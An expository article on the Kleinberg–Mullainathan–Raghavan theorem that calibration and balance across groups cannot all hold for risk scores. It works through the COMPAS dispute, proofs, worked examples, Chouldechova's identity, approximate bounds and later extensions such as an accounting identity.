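# The Kleinberg–Mullainathan–Raghavan impossibility theorem for fair risk scores

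## The COMPAS dispute and the three fairness conditions

The Kleinberg–Mullainathan–Raghavan theorem is about risk scores, numbers between 0 and 1 that estimate the probability that a person has some property, such as carrying a disease or being arrested again within two years. Two requirements seem reasonable when a score covers two groups of people. First, in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 should have the property, and likewise for every other score. Second, people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and the same should hold for people who don't have it. The theorem shows that no score can meet both requirements unless the property is equally common in the two groups or the data predict it perfectly.

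Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Kleinberg was a computer scientist at Cornell University, Raghavan his graduate student, and Mullainathan an economist at Harvard. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2016, and a version appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science.

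### ProPublica against Northpointe

The paper grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant) that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit further crimes. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10, labeled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Race is not an input. In Broward County, Florida, the scores mainly informed decisions about whether to release people before trial.

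In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation arguing that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. In the theorem's terms, defendants with such an arrest form the *positive class* and the rest the *negative class*. The reporters then labelled any score of 5 or more "higher risk" and counted the mistakes.

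| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share in the positive class) | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
| False positive rate (share of the negative class labelled higher risk) | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negative rate (share of the positive class labelled low risk) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
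| Positive predictive value (share of those labelled higher risk who are in the positive class) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

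Northpointe did not dispute that the error rates differed, but replied that they were the wrong thing to measure. In a passage that ProPublica quoted in its answer, the company called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores have different distributions. Northpointe thought the test should be whether a given score carried the same information about a Black defendant as about a white one.

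COMPAS did fairly well by that test. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases in a Washington Post article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Of the defendants who scored 7, 60% of the white and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended, and the rates were close at the other nine scores too. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reported rearrest rates by risk label in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rebuttal of ProPublica: 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium, and 73% and 75% at high. The match is approximate, and looser for violent crime, where the rates at high risk were 38% and 47%. In each of these comparisons, Black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label. Closing these gaps would mean raising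 Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants' scores, which would widen the disparity ProPublica found.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because they were dividing by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They made up 45% of all Black defendants with no new arrest, which is ProPublica's figure, but only 37% of all Black defendants labeled higher risk. The 349 white defendants who were labeled higher risk but had no new arrest made up 23% of all white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of all white defendants labeled higher risk. So a higher-risk label was slightly more likely to be a mistake when the defendant was white. The two totals are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in its answer to Northpointe, where it described the 45% as the share of "higher risk" Black defendants whom the tool had misclassified.

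Which total to divide by depends on the point of view. A judge who sees the label wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get the label anyway. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University whom ProPublica interviewed, thought the tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

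Flores and colleagues also objected that the recidivism scale was meant for people on probation or parole, not for pretrial defendants, and that ProPublica should not have grouped medium scores with high ones. They reran the count with only scores of 8 to 10 as "high". False positive rates fell to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants, while false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. The racial disparity remained, and the ratio of Black to white false positive rates grew.

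*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set lacked a proper cut-off on screening dates and so contained too many recidivists. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which means the base rates and positive predictive values in the table above are too high. The false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica's case rested, hardly change. Another problem is that the data record arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce more arrests for the same conduct.

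Kleinberg first hoped to find a score that would satisfy everybody. "We thought, can we fix it?" he recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. He, Raghavan and Mullainathan analyzed the Broward data and concluded that the difference in base rates prevented this. Three other groups of researchers independently reached similar conclusions in the same months.

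### The model

To state the conflict exactly, Kleinberg and colleagues built a model general enough to cover COMPAS, medical tests and the targeting of online advertisements.

Each person has a *feature vector*, written σ, which contains everything the scorer knows about them, such as that they are 24 years old and have two prior arrests and a felony charge. Among the people who share σ, a fraction p_σ belongs to the positive class. The data doesn't distinguish these people, so any scoring procedure has to treat them as interchangeable. The model assumes that the scorer knows p_σ exactly for every σ, whereas real scorers have to estimate it. This assumption makes the impossibility result stronger, because if a scorer with perfect statistical knowledge cannot meet the conditions in some population, a scorer with worse knowledge cannot meet them either.

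Each person also belongs to group 1 or group 2. A fraction a_tσ of group t has feature vector σ, and these fractions differ between the groups. Two people with the same σ have the same probability p_σ of being in the positive class, regardless of group.

That last assumption is compatible with race having predictive value beyond a person's record. In that case, adding group membership to the feature vector splits σ into two vectors, one for each group, each with its own probability. The model then applies as before. The theorem therefore covers scores that use race openly as well as scores that ignore it.

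The scorer sorts people into *bins*. Everyone in bin b receives the same score v_b, which is meant to be the probability that a person in that bin belongs to the positive class. The sorting rule consists of numbers X_σb, the fraction of people with feature vector σ who go to bin b. This fraction is usually 0 or 1, but the model also allows lotteries that spread people with identical records over several bins. The model covers any such rule, whether it comes from software or a judge's habits.

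COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, not probabilities. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024) converts them to probabilities by replacing each score with the fraction of defendants at that score who were rearrested. Northpointe's defence required only that defendants with the same score, such as 7, have the same rearrest rate in both groups. The theorem's version of calibration also requires that this common rate equal the score itself, which the conversion ensures.

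### Three conditions

Group t has N_t people, of whom μ_t are in the positive class and n_tσ = a_tσ N_t have feature vector σ.

*Calibration within groups* requires that in each group, a fraction v_b of the people in bin b belong to the positive class. For every group t and bin b:

Σ_σ n_tσ p_σ X_σb = v_b Σ_σ n_tσ X_σb

The left side is the expected number of positive-class people from group t in the bin. The right side is the bin's score times the expected number of people from group t in it.

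Kleinberg and colleagues count calibration as a fairness condition because it makes scores mean what they are supposed to mean in each group. If calibration fails, someone using the scores has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In his lecture *On Algorithms and Fairness*, Kleinberg gives the example of hospitals that hire doctors by a score. If, among doctors hired at the same score, the women are more likely than the men to be good, it would be rational for a patient who knows this to pick a doctor partly by gender.

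*Balance for the positive class* requires that members of the positive class have the same average score in both groups. In symbols, the quantity

(1/μ_t) Σ_σ Σ_b n_tσ p_σ X_σb v_b

must be the same for t = 1 and t = 2. *Balance for the negative class* is the matching requirement for everybody else, that

(1/(N_t − μ_t)) Σ_σ Σ_b n_tσ (1 − p_σ) X_σb v_b

be the same for t = 1 and t = 2.

Both balance conditions are based on the idea that people who go on to behave alike should be treated alike. If the negative class in one group has a higher average score than the negative class in the other, the people in the higher-scoring class are put at a disadvantage although they have, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, "done nothing to warrant these higher scores". In the advertising case, women who want to see a football advertisement should get the same average score as men who want to see it.

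The two balance conditions generalise ProPublica's complaint. If a tool gives out only the scores 0 and 1, the average score of the negative class is the false positive rate, and the average score of the positive class is one minus the false negative rate. With finer scores, the averages also depend on how far off each score was, so a defendant with no later arrest raises the negative class's average more at 0.9 than at 0.6. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica objected to violations of balance, and Northpointe defended the tool by arguing that it was calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to settle such conflicts, though they call calibration "clearly crucial" for a risk tool and say more mildly that violations of balance may still be important to know about.

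*Statistical parity*, which is separate from the three conditions, requires the average score over all members to be the same in both groups. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines it for decisions as detaining an equal proportion of each racial group. Statistical parity does not depend on who reoffends. The balance conditions compare only people with the same outcome, so they allow one group to have a higher average score if a larger share of its members is in the positive class. For example, a scorer with perfect foresight gives 1 to everyone in the positive class and 0 to everyone else. These scores satisfy calibration and both balance conditions, but they violate statistical parity whenever the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes a central goal or a legal duty, but think it is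 neither feasible nor desirable in much of risk assessment.

### A two-bin example

The conflict appears in a small example with two groups of 1,000 people and only two feature vectors, one with p_σ = 0.2 and one with p_σ = 0.8. The scorer puts everyone with the first vector in a bin scored 0.2 and everyone with the second in a bin scored 0.8. Group 1 has 500 people in each bin, and Group 2 has 800 in the low bin and 200 in the high one.

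| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bin scored 0.2 | 500 people, 100 in the positive class | 800 people, 160 in the positive class |
| Bin scored 0.8 | 500 people, 400 in the positive class | 200 people, 160 in the positive class |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score, positive class | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score, negative class | 0.32 | 0.235 |

Calibration holds exactly. In the low bin, 100 of 500 and 160 of 800 are both 20%, and in the high bin, 400 of 500 and 160 of 200 are both 80%.

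Balance fails for both classes. In the positive class, group 1 has 100 people at 0.2 and 400 at 0.8, for an average score of (20 + 320)/500 = 0.68. Group 2 has 160 people at each score, for an average of (32 + 128)/320 = 0.50. In the negative class, group 1 has 400 people at 0.2 and 100 at 0.8, for an average of (80 + 80)/500 = 0.32. Group 2 has 640 people at 0.2 and 40 at 0.8, for an average of (128 + 32)/680, or about 0.235.

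The averages differ because the groups fill the bins in different proportions. Four-fifths of group 1's positive class is in the high bin, compared with half of group 2's. The difference isn't due to careless scoring, since every person's score is exactly the p_σ of their feature vector, the best estimate possible from the data.

If a court detained everyone in the high bin, the positive predictive value would be 80% in both groups, the kind of parity Northpointe cited in defense of COMPAS. But the false positive rate would be 20% in group 1 and about 6% in group 2, and the false negative rate would be 20% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. ProPublica objected to this kind of disparity in error rates.

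## Why the three conditions cannot hold together

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a risk score satisfies calibration within groups and balance for both classes in some population, then either the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that p_σ is 0 or 1 for every feature vector σ. The two-bin example above meets neither exception, since its base rates are 50% and 32% and its probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. No other way of binning those people would therefore have satisfied all three conditions.

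### The proof

If k people from group t are in a bin with score v_b, their scores add up to k·v_b. Calibration requires that k·v_b of them belong to the positive class, so the group's total score in the bin equals its number of positive-class members there. Summing over all bins gives group t a total score of μ_t, the size of its positive class. Dividing this total by the group's size, N_t, shows that its average score equals its base rate, p_t = μ_t/N_t.

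Now let x be the average score of the negative class and y the average score of the positive class. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Since a fraction p_t of group t is in the positive class, its average score is also (1 − p_t)x + p_t·y, and therefore

(1 − p_t)x + p_t·y = p_t

for t = 1 and t = 2. Subtracting the second group's equation from the first group's gives

(p_1 − p_2)(y − x) = p_1 − p_2.

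If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y = 1 and x = 0.

Under balance, replacing a negative-class member of a group with a positive-class member raises the group's total score by y − x, where x and y are the average scores of the negative and positive classes. Calibration requires the total to rise by 1. Unless the scores separate the classes completely, y − x is less than 1, so the gap between the groups' average scores is smaller than the gap between their base rates.

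It remains to show that x = 0 and y = 1 imply perfect prediction. The positive class can average 1 only if all its members score 1, and the negative class can average 0 only if all its members score 0. Suppose 30% of the people with some feature vector σ were in the positive class, so that p_σ = 0.3. These people are indistinguishable to the scoring rule, so any bin that received a share of them would contain members of both classes and would need a score of both 0 and 1. The same contradiction arises for any p_σ strictly between 0 and 1, so every p_σ is 0 or 1.

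Each group's equation is a line in the x-y plane. The line is y = 1 − x for a base rate of 0.50 and y = 1 − 2.125x for a base rate of 0.32. In the plot, the digits mark the two lines and the asterisk marks where they meet.

```
 y
1.0 |*
0.9 |    2   1
0.8 |        2       1
0.7 |           2            1
0.6 |               2                1
0.5 |                   2                    1
0.4 |                       2
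0.32|                          2
    +------------------------------------------ x
     0       0.1     0.2     0.3     0.4     0.5
```

A calibrated score puts each group somewhere on its own line. In the two-bin example, group 1 is at (0.32, 0.68) and group 2 at about (0.235, 0.50). Balance requires both groups to be at the same point, and the only point on both lines is (0, 1).

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, draw the same lines with 1 − y in place of y, and show where they end. The lower end of each line is the score that gives every member of the group its base rate, because no calibrated score is less accurate than that. In (x, y) coordinates, the lower ends for the two groups here are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.32, 0.32). Better data move a group up its line towards (0, 1), but the group stays on the line as long as its scores are calibrated.

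### The two exceptions and the scope

Both exceptions satisfy all three conditions. With perfect prediction, the scorer can give 0 to everyone in the negative class and 1 to everyone in the positive class. Calibration then holds, and the average scores of the two classes are 0 and 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates.

If both groups have base rate p, the scorer can put everyone in one bin with score p. This satisfies calibration because a fraction p of each group belongs to the positive class. It also satisfies balance because the average score is p for both classes in both groups.

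Equal base rates make a fair score possible, but they don't make every calibrated score fair. The two lines coincide, and the groups can still be at different points on the shared line. (In their informal sketch of the proof, Kleinberg and colleagues write that any x and y will do in this case. In fact x and y still have to lie on the line.)

The argument does not depend on how people are assigned to bins, so the theorem applies to every rule the model covers, including human judgement, lotteries and rules that openly use race or sex.

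A yes-or-no classifier sorts people into two bins, labelled positive and negative, but gives no explicit scores. Kleinberg and colleagues afterwards score each bin by the fraction of its people who belong to the positive class. Calibration then requires this fraction to be the same for both groups in each bin. If the two bins have different scores, balance for the positive class means equal false negative rates across the groups, and balance for the negative class means equal false positive rates.

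### Chouldechova's identity

Working independently at Carnegie Mellon University, Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no labels. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number of correct positive labels is pN(1 − FNR). For each correct positive label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the size of the negative class, (1 − p)N, gives

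FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

In ProPublica's data, the three factors for Black defendants are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is the 44.8% false positive rate that ProPublica reported. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, only the first factor would differ, at 0.65, and the white false positive rate would be 27.5%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced a gap of 17 percentage points in false positive rates, compared with the actual 21.

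Chouldechova's conditions apply to labels at a chosen cut-off, whereas those of Kleinberg and colleagues apply to the scores. Chouldechova also requires equal PPV, which is weaker than calibration because it constrains only the people labelled positive. This allows an exception that the Kleinberg theorem excludes. For example, a rule could label 30% of the positive class in each group as positive, and nobody else. PPV is then 100%, FPR is 0 and FNR is 70% in both groups, whatever the base rates. But with base rates of 50% and 32%, the positive class makes up 41% of the people labelled negative in the first group and 25% in the second, so calibration fails.

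Calibrated scores can still give two groups different positive predictive values (PPV) when a cut-off turns the scores into labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, most people labelled positive may score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. A positive label is then correct more often in the first group, even though the scores are calibrated for both. Chouldechova claimed in the first version of the paper that PPV would be equal, and corrected this in Chouldechova (2017).

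Calibrated scores can still produce labels with equal error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when such scores exist for a given cut-off, and used them to remove the error disparities of COMPAS while keeping calibration. Suppose that, for the two groups with base rates of 50% and 32%, the data allow labels with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in each group, and the rule can see group membership. In group 1, 80% of the people labelled positive belong to the positive class, and in group 2, 65% do. The scorer gives them scores of 0.80 and 0.65, and gives the people labelled negative 0.20 and 0.11. These scores are calibrated, and cutting them at 0.5 gives equal error rates. The theorem still holds, since the positive class has an average score of 0.68 in group 1 and 0.54 in group 2. The PPVs also differ, at 80% and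 65%, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

### Statistical parity

Statistical parity conflicts with calibration more directly, without involving the balance conditions. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Statistical parity requires the averages to be the same, so both can hold only when the base rates are equal. In the two-bin example the average scores are 0.50 and 0.32, and equalising them would make the scores miscalibrated for at least one group.

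Kleinberg and colleagues add that statistical parity is also inconsistent with the two balance conditions. If p is the fraction of a group in the positive class, and x and y are the average scores of its negative and positive members, the group's average score is (1 − p)x + p·y, which changes with p unless x = y. They overlook the case where x = y. For example, giving everyone a score of 0.4 satisfies parity and both balance conditions in any population, although it does not help tell the classes apart.

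### When the base rates are equal

The last part of the paper, which has had less attention, covers how good a fair score can be when the base rates are equal, where "fair" means satisfying all three conditions. The one-bin score is fair but does not distinguish between people.

To compare scores, Kleinberg and colleagues define a loss. A person in the negative class with score v adds v to the loss, and a person in the positive class adds 1 − v. Among calibrated scores, the one with the lowest loss gives each feature vector its own bin, scored p_σ, but it may violate balance.

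Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of 50%, and the rule can use group membership. In group 1, half the people have p_σ = 0.2 and half have 0.8. In group 2, half have 0.4 and half have 0.6.

| | Average score, positive class of group 1 | Average score, positive class of group 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature vector in its own bin | 0.68 | 0.52 | 800 |
| Everyone in one bin scored 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

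The most accurate score is unfair here because the data predict outcomes better in group 1. The positive class has an average score of 0.68 in group 1 and 0.52 in group 2, while the negative class averages 0.32 and 0.48. If people with the same feature vector must all go to the same bin, the scorer can only keep a group's two vectors apart, which gives these averages, or merge them, which gives 0.50 for both classes. The averages match across groups only when the vectors are merged in both, so the one-bin score is the only fair one.

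When there are many feature vectors, there are too many ways of merging them to try them all. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that deciding whether any fair rule exists besides the one-bin score is NP-complete if the rule must put everyone with the same feature vector in the same bin. No efficient method is known for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would yield an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

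The proof starts from Subset Sum, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the numbers w_1, …, w_m add up to a target T. Kleinberg and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a population in which both groups have a base rate of 50%:

- Group 1 has two feature vectors. Merging them would lead back to the one-bin score, so any other fair rule keeps them apart, and that fixes the average score of group 1's positive class.
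- Group 2 has m pairs of feature vectors, one for each number. The probabilities within a pair are close together, and different pairs are far apart. Merging pair i lowers the average score of group 2's positive class by an amount proportional to w_i. Merging vectors from different pairs would lower it by too much.
- The numbers are set so that group 2's average matches group 1's exactly when the merged pairs correspond to numbers that add up to T.

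For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, a fair rule would merge the pairs for 3 and 8. A fast method for finding fair rules would therefore also solve Subset Sum quickly. Calibration alone can also be hard to arrange. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (2023) reports that merging a classifier's score values into as many bins as possible while keeping calibration within groups is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

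Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether the problem becomes easy when the rule may split identical people between bins, and no later paper appears to have settled this. They did show that if one calibrated rule gives group 1's positive class the higher average score and another gives group 2's the higher average, randomly assigning people to one rule or the other, with the right odds, makes the averages equal.

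One case is easy to solve with a method that Pleiss and colleagues designed for groups with unequal base rates. Suppose again that the rule can see group membership. The scorer starts from the most accurate score, picks people at random from the group with the better predictions, and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of a group has that group's base rate. In the example, the scorer must replace the scores of eight-ninths of group 1, which lowers its positive-class average from 0.68 to 0.52. Balance for the negative class follows because both groups are on the same line. The total loss is 960, and no fair rule can have a lower loss because group 2's average cannot rise above 0.52. The method serves group 1 poorly, since most of its members now get a score of 0.5.

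In the populations built from Subset Sum, the two groups have no feature vectors in common, so splitting also makes these hard cases easy. The question remains open when the groups share feature vectors and the rule cannot tell their members apart.

### The Pokémon theorem

No score can meet all three conditions in general. Choosing other criteria would not be enough to certify that a model is fair, because Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list can do so.

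Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people who score above 0.5. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The difference between the groups is then a vector, and each criterion measures that vector along one direction. The vector can be zero along every direction in a list of criteria and still be nonzero overall. In that case, the vector's own direction gives another criterion, which the groups fail.

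Such hidden differences exist for every finite list of criteria, provided the data can take infinitely many values. Given m criteria, we can divide the possible data into m + 2 cells and change the share of one group that falls in each cell. The changes must keep all m criteria satisfied and the shares adding up to 1. These requirements give m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns, so some change is always possible, even when the base rates are equal. Here the groups differ although every criterion on the list holds, whereas the Kleinberg theorem is about criteria that exclude one another.

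Equal error rates at every possible cut-off guarantee that each class has the same distribution of scores in both groups. When the base rates differ, only a perfect score can meet this condition and also be calibrated. Replacing equal distributions with equal averages gives the Kleinberg theorem, and the proof is essentially the subtraction above. The proof uses little of what calibration requires. It still works if the groups' average scores differ from their base rates, as long as the difference is the same in both groups, a result that Matsui Smola and Smola credit to a 2024 paper by Stewart and colleagues.

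The Pokémon theorem is very demanding because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation. The failed criterion might be the average number of hours worked, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether such a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem also applies only to data with infinitely many possible values. COMPAS scores take only ten values, so if equal shares of Black and white defendants scored above each of the nine cut-offs, the two groups' score distributions would be identical.

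A short list of criteria can also cover most of the difference between groups. When Matsui Smola and Smola chose the criteria that capture the most variation in the data, two criteria left only about 10% of the measured (squared) difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Reaching 10% took 12 criteria for men and women in a standard income data set, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. However, these criteria are mathematical combinations of the features, which a court or regulator would be unlikely to write down as rules.

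## What happens when the conditions need hold only approximately

Nobody expects a real risk tool to meet the three conditions exactly. In the COMPAS dispute, rearrest rates of 60% and 61% at the same score counted as equal. So it matters whether the impossibility still holds when we allow small deviations.

### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a second theorem for this case. It relaxes the conditions by a tolerance ε, such as 0.05:

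- *Calibration*: in each group, the number of positive-class people in a bin lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the number that the bin's score predicts. (The paper prints 1 − ε for both limits, which is a misprint.)
- *Balance*: for each class, one group's average score lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the other's.

These are relative errors. With ε = 0.05, between 76% and 84% of the people in a bin scored 0.8 may belong to the positive class, but in a bin scored 0.1 the range is only 9.5% to 10.5%.

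The theorem says that if a score meets all three relaxed conditions, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positive class has an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The function f shrinks to 0 as ε does, and the proof gives it explicitly:

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

The proof follows the exact one but keeps track of the slack. Adding up the relaxed calibration condition over all bins shows that each group's total score is close to the size of its positive class. Whatever part of that total the positive class does not receive must go to the negative class. Let y₁ be the positive class's average score in group 1, and let group 2 have the higher base rate. The two balance conditions then give

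(1 − 2ε + ε² − y₁) · p₂/(1 − p₂) ≤ (1 + ε − y₁) · p₁/(1 − p₁).

If y₁ is well below 1, the two brackets are nearly equal, and the base rates must be close as well. If the base rates differ by more than √ε, the inequality implies that y₁ is at least 1 − √ε(2√ε + 3/4). The corresponding lower bound for group 2 is smaller by another ε, which gives f.

| Tolerance ε | f(ε) | Base rates within | or positive-class averages of at least |
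|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 3 points | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.105 | 10.5 points | 0.895 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 32 points | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 54 points | 0.46 |

At the tolerances people use in practice, this bound constrains very little. Most pairs of groups that people compare have base rates within 32 points of each other, so when ε is 5% they satisfy the theorem's conclusion whatever their scores are. For the 12-point gap in ProPublica's data, the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 1.2%. Kleinberg and colleagues needed only some f that goes to 0 as ε does, and they did not look for the tightest one.

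### A sharper formula for calibrated scores

If calibration holds exactly, the two line equations from the exact proof give much more. Write x_t and y_t for the average scores of the negative and positive classes in group t, so that (1 − p_t)x_t + p_t·y_t = p_t. Subtracting group 2's equation from group 1's and collecting terms gives

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − (y₂ − x₂)) = (1 − p₁)(x₁ − x₂) + p₁(y₁ − y₂).

The right side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. The left side is the gap in base rates multiplied by how far group 2's scores fall short of fully separating its classes. In the two-bin example, the left side is 0.18 × (1 − 0.265) = 0.132, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.085 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.132. Any calibrated score with the same separation in group 2 must therefore have a balance gap of at least 0.132 in at least one class.

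The square root in f also follows from the formula. If both balance gaps are at most ε, the product on the left is at most ε, so at least one of its two factors is at most √ε. But the product is more informative than either factor. With a tolerance of 0.05 and base rates 18 points apart, the separation y₂ − x₂ has to be at least 0.72. In the example it is 0.26, so the formula rules this case out at that tolerance, although the general bound allows it.

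ProPublica's counts let us apply this to a real tool, COMPAS, by replacing each label with the rearrest rate among defendants of the same race who received it. Black defendants then score 0.63 or 0.35 and white defendants 0.59 or 0.29, and both sets of scores are calibrated. The positive class averages 0.55 among Black defendants and 0.45 among white defendants, and the negative class averages 0.48 and 0.36. The weighted gap is 0.110, nearly as large as the base-rate gap of 0.121, because the two classes have similar average scores (the separation is only 0.087 for white defendants). Reducing the weighted gap to 0.05 would require a separation of about 0.59.

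Miscalibration can reduce the imbalance. Matsui Smola and Smola define a group's calibration gap as its base rate minus its average score. If we don't assume calibration, we add group 1's calibration gap minus group 2's to the right side of the formula. In the example, giving everyone a score of 0.41 removes both balance gaps, but it makes group 1's average too low by 0.09 and group 2's too high by 0.09. The calibration gaps are then 0.09 and −0.09, and they differ by 0.18, the full difference in base rates.

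### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put this exchange between miscalibration and imbalance into a single equation. They assume only that the score is *globally calibrated*, meaning that a fraction v of all the people scored v belong to the positive class when we pool the groups. Within a group, the fraction may be different. For such a score,

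weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (s₁ − s₀),

where s₁ is group 1's share of the positive class and s₀ its share of the negative class. Miscalibration at a given score is the difference between the groups' positive-class rates at that score, and imbalance is the difference between their average scores within a class. Each difference has a weight, namely the fraction of the population at that score or in that class, times q(1 − q), where q is group 1's share of those people. Places where nearly everyone belongs to one group therefore count for little.

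The proof splits covariances. Let Y be the outcome, Z the score and G group membership, with G = 1 for group 1. The covariance of Y and G consists of the covariance of Z and G plus whatever association between outcome and group remains among people with the same score, which is the miscalibration term. The covariance of Z and G splits in turn into a part that runs through the outcome and a part that remains among people with the same outcome, which is the imbalance term. Putting the two together gives

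miscalibration + imbalance = Var(Y) · (1 − (y − x)) · (s₁ − s₀),

with x and y now averaged over both groups. For a globally calibrated score, the first two factors multiply to the mean squared error.

In the two-bin example, everyone's outcome has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the mean squared error. Group 1 makes up 500 of the 820 people in the positive class and 500 of the 1,180 in the negative class, so its shares of the two classes differ by 0.186. The right side is 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.0298. On the left, miscalibration is zero, and the positive and negative classes contribute 0.0176 and 0.0122, which also sum to 0.0298.

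| Score | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance, positive class | Imbalance, negative class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8, by feature vector | 0.160 | 0 | 0.0176 | 0.0122 | 0.0298 |
| Each group's base rate | 0.234 | 0 | 0.0176 | 0.0259 | 0.0435 |
| 0.41 for everyone | 0.242 | 0.0450 | 0 | 0 | 0.0450 |

Elzayn and Goldin call this total the "total unfairness budget". The exact theorem follows because the budget can be zero only if there is no error or the base rates are equal. They also conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate score has a smaller budget to distribute.

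That conclusion holds only for the net total, because violations in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example with equal base rates, the most accurate score has balance gaps of 0.16 in opposite directions for the two classes, but its budget is zero. Scoring everyone 0.5 is less accurate but leaves no gaps. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity is signed and that they do not claim such offsets are ethically acceptable.

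The identity also applies to yes-or-no labels if each label's score is the share of people with that label, pooled across groups, who are in the positive class. ProPublica's counts then give a total of 0.0263, of which 0.0147 is imbalance and 0.0116 (44%) is miscalibration, even though the tool's defenders stressed its calibration. Some of the miscalibration may come from collapsing ten scores into two labels.

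Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard data sets covering income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model without the protected attribute, adding features step by step and recalibrating each model. The measured total stayed close to the predicted line and fell as accuracy improved. Since the identity is a theorem, these results mainly show that estimation error was small.

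In their second, more informative experiment, they applied fairness methods from two open-source libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. Most also lost accuracy and so raised the total. Penalising a logistic regression for imbalance reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration by more. Penalising imbalance in the positive class alone sometimes reduced it in the negative class too, but on COMPAS it overcorrected the negative class's imbalance and reversed its sign.

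### Outcomes with more than two values

Everything so far concerns outcomes that either happen or don't. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility can fail when the outcome is a number. Suppose the share of a loan that a borrower repays is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender knows only whether a borrower will repay more than half, and predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. Group 1 makes up 90% of the borrowers in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to the share repaid.

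The predictions are calibrated because, in both groups, borrowers predicted to repay a share of 0.75 repay that share on average. They are also balanced because any two borrowers who repay the same share get the same prediction. Yet the groups' average repayments differ, at 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are far from perfect.

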